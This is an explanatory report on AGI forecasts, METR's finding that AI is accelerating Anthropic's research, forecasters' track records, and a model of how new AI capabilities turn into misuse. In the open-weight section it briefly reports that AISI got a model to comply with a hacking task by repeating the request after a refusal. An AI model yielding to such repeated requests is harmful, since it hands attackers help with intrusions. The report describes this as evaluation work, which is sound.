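A simplified version of the second method, their favourite, takes only a short calculation. It tracks the speed-up minus 1, because a speed-up of 1 means that AI adds nothing. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 in August 2026, a speed-up of 20 for an Automated Coder, and a doubling time of five months for the part above 1. That part must grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

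The current speed-up is the weakest input. The same calculation gives May 2029 with a speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range METR measured in its study of programmers, and September 2027 with a speed-up of 4, the average from Anthropic's staff survey in April. The forecast therefore varies by more than a year and a half depending on how much AI helps programmers today.

The full August forecasts show how far three people can differ over one model. Their median dates for the Automated Coder were November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). All three gave at least a 10% chance of arrival by mid-2027. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance of arrival after April 2030, while Lifland gave a 10% chance of arrival after October 2070. All these dates assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

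Over the next three months, the forecasters' timelines shortened sharply. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By November, all of them thought one would probably arrive in 2027. The biggest reason was METR's report on Anthropic, which they took to mean that AI was already making overall progress 1.7 times as fast. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, that speedup had less than a 4% chance of happening by November.

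They checked the new date with several methods, including one that uses "research taste", which is skill at choosing worthwhile experiments, and one that uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number.

| Method (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Keep only those runs of the model in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026 | Median February 2027 |
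| Extend recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the ECI | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The five methods give fairly similar dates, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Most of them draw on data from Anthropic, and several use METR's report or the same staff surveys. If Anthropic is unusual or the report is wrong, the dates based on them will all be off.

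The February date comes from keeping only the model runs that matched a measurement the model had given a 4% chance. This assumes that the world really took an unlikely path, but the measurement may be too high or the model may be faulty. Lifland and colleagues looked for faults in the model too, but reached no strong conclusions. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, which implies slower growth than most of the remaining runs contained.

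### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. According to extracts that thezvi reproduces, Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. It withheld a few items as too sensitive.

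In return, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the best evidence from METR's roughly 100-page report. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, which they do. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models.

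The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, the company's scores have risen at an estimated 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR describes this as two years of historical progress in one.

That interval understates the uncertainty. Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, points out that the estimate varies more widely under the other choices of method that METR examined. METR's overall judgement is also less precise than the interval. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and its team members did not entirely agree with each other.

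A lot depends on models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, which finished training between July and October. Anthropic's technical document for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, gave a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. thezvi concedes that, with only the released models, one could still argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos and no change in the underlying rate.

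METR is confident that Anthropic's faster progress did not come from faster growth in training compute. Other causes, such as a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough, are harder to rule out and may have started the acceleration in late 2025. According to the summary of METR's reasoning in 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, none of these explains why the acceleration has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration, meaning 80% of the extra speed, not 80% of the research. Four fifths of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, which is roughly how a measured speedup of 1.9 becomes the 1.7 that surprised the AI Futures Project.

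The 1.9 is more trustworthy than the 80% because it comes from test scores, although the public can't check some of them. The 80% is a judgement, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

METR's estimate could be too high. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make normal progress afterwards look like acceleration. The estimate could also be too low if further automation is still increasing the pace.

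Anthropic had made a more modest claim in its August risk report, saying that AI had significantly sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). METR read both the public report and a private version and judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

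Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks", according to his statement as reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

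In a stock-market filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it might be close to its threshold for dramatic acceleration. In a filing on 10 November, it treated the threshold as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, which cites Gizmodo. This falls short of confirming METR's result, because Anthropic's policy also counts acceleration that the company *expects*, so it could meet the threshold without having observed a doubling.

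### Does faster research keep getting faster?

Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in METR's assessment, thinks the result is more significant than it sounds. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much faster the researchers must have become for progress to double.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If each used to supply half of it and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. If software used to supply two thirds, it has to improve two and a half times as fast.

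Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. In the simple model Cotra uses (economists call it Cobb-Douglas), labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, tripling output takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty about both the acceleration and AI's share of it, and estimates a four- to ninefold speed-up in labour. She raises this to perhaps tenfold because faster researchers also use up the easy ideas faster.

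Anthropic's staff gave a similar answer in informal Slack polls, estimating a speed-up of around 12 times with the best internal model, double what they had reported a few months earlier. But METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

Other estimates are much lower. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold speed-up across all of the staff's work very unlikely. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as it used to be, every economic model he tried implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. This result depends heavily on that condition,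 since AI can write long-winded code, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with him.

People may also confuse speed with value. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, participants said AI made them three times as fast, but estimated that it made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR suspects that even these figures are too high.

Either Anthropic's researchers became several times faster within about six months, or part of the reasoning is wrong. The simple model may overstate how much labour the acceleration required, or AI may have caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks. The public evidence can't settle this because the parts that would are redacted.

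Even a real tenfold speed-up does not guarantee an explosion. The outcome depends on whether AI gets better at finding improvements faster than they become harder to find. For illustration, suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If each further doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next three take 9 months, just under 7 and about 5, and an unlimited number of doublings would fit into four years. If each needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows despite the same initial speed-up.

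METR saw no evidence of limits on ideas, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. This favours the faster case only slightly. METR changed its mind about the possible limits several times as it received more detailed information, and is not confident in its conclusion. Its interviewees also said that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. Research that still depends on people has a speed limit that fully automated research might not have.

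### The best case for 2027, and for 2050

The strongest argument for an early date assumes only that progress continues at its recent rate, without accelerating further. One of the AI Futures Project's methods uses this assumption and still predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Favaro and Clark say that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. The remaining work is mostly deciding which experiments to run, and Lifland and colleagues think AI is improving at that too. A sceptic therefore has to explain why progress will slow down soon, which is harder than doubting that it will keep accelerating.

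There are decent reasons to doubt that the acceleration in AI progress will last. Growth in the computing power used for reinforcement learning has to slow once it takes up most of the computing budget, and that budget can't multiply indefinitely. Nearly all the evidence of acceleration also comes from tasks that a program can grade. Research judgement is hard to grade and therefore hard to train, and it was still weak in METR's November tests. If it improves very slowly while AI's other abilities improve quickly, human researchers will become the bottleneck and the acceleration will fade.

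Another source of disagreement is diffusion, or how fast people put new abilities to use. Even if AI took over AI research in 2028, the Forecasting Research Institute's question would still require a commercial system that beats most professionals in *every* mainly non-physical occupation. Some of those jobs depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, or on feedback that takes years to arrive, and faster AI research doesn't make a court case or a building project finish sooner. Long timelines are much easier to defend for this kind of target.

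A date in the 2040s is harder to defend for automated AI research, because it requires that the 2026 results are mistaken or that progress is close to a plateau, and METR looked for a plateau without finding one. A date of 2027 relies heavily on one company's partly hidden data. A forecast with a lot of probability on the next three years and a long tail after them fits this evidence better than confidence in either date.

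Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make people revise a long timeline: AI that can complete software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both are easier to watch for than AGI, and based on METR's latest figures, the first may not be far away.

### If companies slow down on purpose

The 2027 forecast is conditional and has already become less certain. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would start training its next base model in January, at least six weeks late. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. Ta Nea's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that Amodei had proposed waiting 60 to 90 days. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that he wants Congress to require that longer wait of every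 leading developer, and objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether it follows its own rule.

Six weeks is short compared with the roughly 16 months between the earliest and latest results in the AI Futures Project's list. A wait after every model could matter more, depending on its length. The three unreleased models that METR examined finished training roughly six weeks apart. With a 14-day wait, researchers could use each model for about a month before the next was ready. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, the next model would be finished before they could use the previous one, so AI research would always run at least one generation behind. If Congress required the longer wait, the Superhuman AI Researcher might still arrive in 2027, but the November forecast would no longer describe the expected outcome.

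## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been?

It will be years before anyone can score most of today's AGI forecasts, but some smaller forecasts can already be scored, including predictions of AI's scores on particular tests, AI companies' revenue and how much of their working time people would spend using AI. By 2026, most forecasters had underestimated both test scores and revenue. They were more accurate about the economy as a whole, where they expected little visible change, but they overestimated how much the public would worry about AI.

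Older predictions of AGI give no reason to trust experts' dates over other people's. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), compared 95 predictions and found that experts' dates looked no better than those of non-experts, or than predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often expected AI 15 to 25 years after the date of their prediction. Forecasters now have far more measurements to work from, so the recent record is a fairer test of their accuracy.

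### Test scores

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and subject experts. One question was when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Both groups also thought the actual results on three other AI tests were unlikely. General pessimism about technology does not by itself explain these errors, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, against median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts.

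The institute's newer panel has similarly underestimated progress over shorter periods. In 2025, its median expert expected AI to score 75% on the main FrontierMath set of mathematics problems by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 50% (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the best score rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% in September 2026. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, had predicted 32% for the end of 2026.

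Some of that rise may come from changes to the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems, so the panel was forecasting scores on an earlier version. But the faulty problems can't account for the whole rise. Even if AI could never have scored on any of them, 40% on the old set would equal about 69% on the sound problems, still well below 94%.

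The panel's forecasts for LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, were out of date within weeks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the median expert's late-2025 forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53% by the end of 2025, and the two sources do not explain the difference. A reader's comment on the institute's page suggests that scores vary so much because the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Each extra problem adds nearly seven points, so a score of 53% would mean solving eight.

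Forecasts of METR's 80% time horizon were closer. When the panel's spring 2026 survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Todd says AI had already reached what most people expected for the whole year, which is true of the public's forecast and nearly true of the other two.

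The panel's medians look like an extension of the older, slower trend. METR's average doubling time since 2019 is 196 days. At that rate, a horizon of 1.5 hours on 20 April would grow to 3.7 hours by the end of the year. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 6.5 hours. The comparison is rough because the 196 days comes from 50% horizons. Todd, who predicted 6 hours, gives a similar explanation for his own earlier misses. In early 2025, he did not know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the two trends.

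He also misjudged how test scores rise over time. On many tests, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much improvement as going from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two points next year will guess much too low until the test is nearly solved.

Few forecasters expected AI to get its recent results in research mathematics so soon. Todd reports that in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The median expert on the 2025 panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in September 2026. Mathematicians have not yet validated it, and doing so could take years, but AI has solved many lesser open problems since.

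A different group of forecasters did well on tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey by the website AI Digest around the end of 2024.

| Question for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended machine-learning problems (RE-Bench; a human expert's solution scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 88% | 80.9% |
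| Professional hacking contests (Cybench) | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

These respondents were not typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and social media, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Some also answered after OpenAI announced a FrontierMath score of 24%, which it did while the survey was open. Still, their results show that people don't always underestimate AI.

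Ajeya Cotra, who came third in that survey, has both overestimated and underestimated progress. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she reports that she expected too much progress in 2025 on nearly every test except FrontierMath. For the end of 2026, she predicted a 50% time horizon of 24 hours, which already looked too low to her by early March. Some public predictions for 2025 were much further off. One person quoted in *2025 in AI predictions* expected AI to score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year. The best score listed there is 37.2%. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were also slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

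### Revenue, adoption and the wider economy

Even people who expected AGI soon made revenue forecasts that were too low. The AI Digest group's median for 2025 was about half the true figure of $30.4 billion, partly because the group started from a baseline that was too low. The survey put the three companies' annualised revenue at $4.7 billion, but the OpenAI part of that figure was months old, and Epoch AI thinks about $6.4 billion would have been right. Applying the group's expected growth to the better figure gives about $22 billion, which is still well short. Forecasts for 2026 were also too low. According to Todd, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion between them by the end of the year, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July.

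Forecasters also underestimated how much work AI would assist with by the end of 2025, but they seem to have overestimated how fast that share would grow. Todd says most forecasters expected 4%, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Murphy and colleagues note that the panel was given a starting figure of 2% for late 2024, which the economists who produced it later revised to a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. The forecasters therefore expected the share to double, but it grew by about 40%, if the 4.1% and 5.7% estimates are comparable.

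Most forecasters expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and Todd says there hasn't been one. He gives no figures, and there could be losses in particular jobs that don't show up in national totals. Still, AI has nearly solved FrontierMath about four years earlier than the experts predicted, without visibly changing GDP.

### How the AI 2027 scenario is doing

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than any human) by the end of that year. The scenario includes enough dates and numbers for the project to check it against events.

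The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) grades each of the scenario's predictions by pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast as predicted. For example, AI 2027 had the leading company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, after about six months, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace. Overall, the report put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, while scores on SWE-bench Verified were well behind, at 74.5% in mid-2025 against a prediction of 85%.

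The overall grade depends heavily on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, so the grade is averaged by category. Counting every prediction equally gives an average of 75%, or a median of 84%. The time-horizon prediction has two grades because the graph originally published with it contained a mistake. Progress was at 66% of the pace shown on that graph, but 104% of the pace implied by the model behind it.

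In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. Progress had sped up, but the grade would have risen anyway because they had stopped counting older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores that had been far behind. The biggest miss was public concern about AI, which grew much more in the scenario than in the chosen survey. The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but Lifland and colleagues see no sign of that. They graded their own predictions, though they have published the individual predictions and grades.

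*AI 2027*'s authors did not all share its forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says its timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Lifland's own median for AI that could replace programmers was 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) shows that Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleague Nikola Jurkovic moved their AGI dates later during 2025, and that Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier again in 2026. Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding was 2029 in early 2026, but by August it was November 2027.

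Kokotajlo's median moved by more than a year in about half a year, so anyone who plans around such a date should expect it to move again before the plan is finished. Revising a forecast is still sensible when the evidence changes.

### What a good record says about AGI dates

Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time. Checking this takes many forecasts. In January 2026, Cotra named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of doing by the end of the year, and five harder ones at about 20%. Her August review, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), finds that AI had clearly done two of the first five, beating a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem in that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and had probably done a third, making a simple visual novel. Of the harder five, it was unclear whether AI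 had written a publishable mathematics paper. It had not done the other four, and was far from being able to organise a 100-guest wedding.

She concludes that AI is reaching these milestones 30% to 50% faster than she expected. Even if four of the first five predictions come true, that won't show that her 80% confidence was right, because someone whose "80%" predictions come true only 60% of the time would still get at least four out of five about a third of the time.

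The accuracy of AGI forecasts is even harder to assess, because AGI can arrive only once. One outcome can't establish whether a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 was a good estimate. Dozens of resolved questions about AI tests would help less than the same number of independent questions, since one strong model can raise every score at once.

Forecasters' accuracy over a year or two is also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant link between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their views on long-term risks. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted 2025 about as well as people who expected it later. Two forecasters can agree on next year's test scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because only one of them thinks the tests measure most of what matters.

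The tests are also an unusual sample of what people want AI to do. Cotra notes that she chose her tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. The record therefore probably overstates how fast AI is improving at work that is hard to specify, such as caring for a patient over several years.

Simple trend extrapolation is hard to beat for forecasts a year or two ahead. In the tournament, individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but there was no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The no-change rule did well partly because many questions were about rare events that did not happen. Its accuracy on those questions is little help in forecasting a terrorist attack, because the rule would appear accurate every year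 until an attack happened.

### Wrong about scores, wrong about harm?

Forecasters have underestimated some of the abilities that matter most for misuse. In the AI Digest survey, their largest error on a test was in hacking, where they underestimated AI's score by 20 percentage points. The median forecaster also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from medium to high during 2025, which it did. Epoch AI thinks people had also underestimated how much AI could help non-experts, much as biology experts had misjudged when AI would match virologists on a test.

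A higher risk rating does not mean that an attack has occurred. The same survey also overestimated public concern by a factor of three, so even its forecasts about the world outside the laboratory were not all wrong in the same direction. A planner therefore cannot apply a single correction to every forecast about AI.

Suppose a forecaster expects AI to acquire a certain hacking skill at the start of 2030, and expects one kind of attack to double from 10 a year to 20 once criminals use it. The skill arrives at the start of 2027 instead. If criminals start using it immediately, there will be 60 attacks in the three years before 2030, twice the 30 in the forecast. If they take two years to start using it, there will be 40. If software owners use the same skill to repair the flaws first, there may be no extra attacks. In each case the forecaster expected the skill three years too late, but the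 forecast number of attacks could be anywhere from correct to half the actual number.

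## How does a new AI capability turn into actual misuse?

How much misuse a new AI capability leads to depends on people as well as on the AI. A simple model multiplies three numbers:

harmful events per year = willing actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success

Suppose 200 criminal groups run a certain kind of fraud, each makes 50 serious attempts a year, and 2% of attempts succeed. That gives 200 successful frauds a year. If AI doubles the chance of success and nothing else changes, the total rises to 400. If banks then introduce checks that stop half of the frauds that would have worked, the total goes back to 200, even though the AI is as capable as before.

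The model counts events and ignores how bad they are, so a forecaster who wants total losses also has to estimate the average loss.

### What raises or lowers each number

AI can increase the number of willing actors by giving people who lack skill or money a way to commit crimes they already wanted to commit. Safeguards such as identity checks may deter some of them. But AI doesn't give most people a motive, and very few people have one for some harms, such as biological attacks. If one would-be attacker appears every ten years, makes a single attempt and has a 1% chance of success, the model gives an average of one success every thousand years. AI that raised the chance to 5% would make the risk five times as high, or one success every 200 years, but decades of records would probably show no difference.

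The number of misuse attempts depends on labour and money. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, organised groups in Southeast Asia commit most of the cryptocurrency investment fraud against Americans, using trafficking victims as forced labour. Someone has to keep talking to each target until the target sends money. A chatbot could hold many such conversations at once, and a cheaper chatbot could hold more for the same budget. Developers can reduce the number of attempts by limiting usage and closing accounts.

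AI raises a scam's chance of success when it makes the deception more convincing, such as by copying a relative's voice. Defenders can lower that chance without knowing whether the scammer used AI. Through Operation Level Up, for example, the FBI contacts people while a scammer is still deceiving them. An FBI agent quoted in WMAR's *You’re on a hit list* estimates that this prevented over $200 million in losses in 2025.

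The three numbers also affect each other. A better chance of success attracts newcomers, who are usually less skilled. Suppose 100 skilled groups each make 10 attempts a year and succeed 10% of the time, for 100 successes. AI then lets 400 novice groups join, each making 10 attempts a year and succeeding 2% of the time. Total successes rise to 180 a year, but the average success rate falls from 10% to 3.6%. A bank that tracked only the success rate would wrongly conclude that its defences had improved.

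AI can also get much better at something criminals do without misuse increasing. A gang that already writes convincing emails gains little from a model that writes them too. Another gang may already be stealing as much money as it can launder, so a model that could help it steal more would be of little use.

### How soon outsiders get a new capability

The diffusion lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its availability to people outside the developer's control. Researchers usually estimate it by taking the best open-weight model and counting how many months earlier closed models with the same test scores were released.

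In May 2026, Epoch AI used the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general capability, to estimate that the best open-weight models had lagged the frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

In July, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models trail the best closed models in hacking ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* bases this estimate mainly on GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier, though AISI treats this as weaker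 evidence because it has few such simulations.

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the same model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as comparable to closed models from December 2025 in general capability and from February 2026 in hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a newer estimate for hacking, from October.

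| Who, and when | What they compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General capability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
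| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The true lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. If so, Epoch AI's four-month lag would be nearly eight months. The post also cautions that people who run private tests often use outside companies to host the open-weight models, and poor hosting could lower the scores. But CAISI hosted GLM-5.2 itself and still found it much weaker than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test, although Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2 above the later Opus 4.7 at coding.

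All these estimates measure how long ago closed models passed the level that open-weight models have now reached. Open-weight models may take a different amount of time to reach today's frontier. Two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made unusually large advances in hacking in April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would match them between August and November, but AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances.

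Not everyone who downloads a model can run it. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on specialised data-centre chips. An attacker could rent similar chips, but the rental company might notice what they were being used for. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year, so a lag of about a year is a better estimate for someone who wants to run everything at home.

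Some misuse starts before any open-weight model has caught up, because people find ways around the safeguards on closed ones. A company that hosts its own model can watch for this, block requests and ban users, but it permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. It can still train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a hacking task, AISI only had to repeat the request a few times to get it to comply. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused to develop an attack on a piece of software when the request included no harmful purpose.

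### The falling price of the same ability

AISI also compared what models cost on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. In one pair, the cost per task fell 60% in about four months, from $15.17 with Claude Opus 4.6 to $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In another, it fell 98% in about five months, from $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 to $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

A budget of $1,000 would buy 80 attempts at $12.50 each, or about 3,570 at $0.28. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.8 to about 36. A lower price matters much less to an attacker who gets only one chance at a well-guarded target, or to a fraudster who runs out of people to contact.

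These comparisons use particular companies' advertised prices and don't establish a steady rate of decline. They also cover only tasks that both models completed easily. On harder tasks, the cheaper model might need many more attempts or fail altogether.

### How the lag changes a forecast for 2030

Suppose again that a frontier model acquires a hacking skill at the start of 2027, and that criminals' use of it adds 10 attacks a year. If they start as soon as an open-weight model has the skill, the number of extra attacks before 2030 depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier.

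| Lag | Criminals have the skill from | Exposed months before 2030 | Extra attacks before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | May 2027 | 32 | About 27 |
| 12 months | January 2028 | 24 | 20 |
| 24 months | January 2029 | 12 | 10 |

If the frontier model acquires the skill a year later, each case loses 12 months of exposure, leaving 20, 12 and none. Mistaking a four-month lag for a 24-month lag therefore causes as large an error as misjudging the frontier date by 20 months.

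Based on measurements from 2026, four to eight months is the best starting estimate of the lag for hacking. A 24-month lag would make sense if the leading open-weight developers stopped publishing their best models, or if criminals took well over a year to adopt them.

### How much does AI add?

Criminals used the telephone, search engines and each other's advice long before chatbots. Marginal risk is the risk that an AI model adds to what people could already do without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose measuring uplift as a ratio:

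U = performance with AI / performance without AI

The people without AI still get ordinary tools such as web search. Vaccaro and colleagues also want to test the AI alone, to find out whether the person contributes anything.

A ratio such as U is easy to compare across tasks, but a forecaster also needs to know the chance of success without AI. If AI raises a novice's chance from 1% to 3%, U is 3. If it raises an expert's from 50% to 52%, U is only 1.04, yet both get two more successes per hundred attempts. If people have no chance without AI and some chance with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the model has given someone a new ability. The warning is useful, but an infinite U can't be used to forecast attacks, because forecasting them requires the actual chance of success with AI.

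There are few good measurements of uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone attempting misuse. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found samples that were too small, missing control groups and methods too different to compare. They want studies large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting a fivefold uplift. Because such studies take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using test scores to estimate the uplift of minor new model versions released between studies.

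A developer that compares each new model only with the one before it can miss a growing risk. If each release raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth, every increase looks modest, but after five releases the chance is about two and a half times as high as at the start.

### What the FBI counted

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which collects reports of online crime from the American public, added a section on AI to its 2025 figures. It received 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of nearly $893 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Cyber-enabled Crimes Defrauded Americans Of $21 Bln* (2026). AI-related cases made up 2.2% of its 1,008,597 complaints and about 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total losses.

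Investment fraud accounts for $632 million of the AI-related losses. iTnews reports much smaller losses from other crimes: over $30 million from scams in which criminals impersonate executives or business contacts, over $19 million from romance scams, and over $5 million from calls in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble. Newsmax's *AI Helped Fuel $21 Billion in Cybercrime Losses in 2025* (2026) reports almost $800 million lost to people posing as government officials, but this figure includes scams that didn't involve AI.

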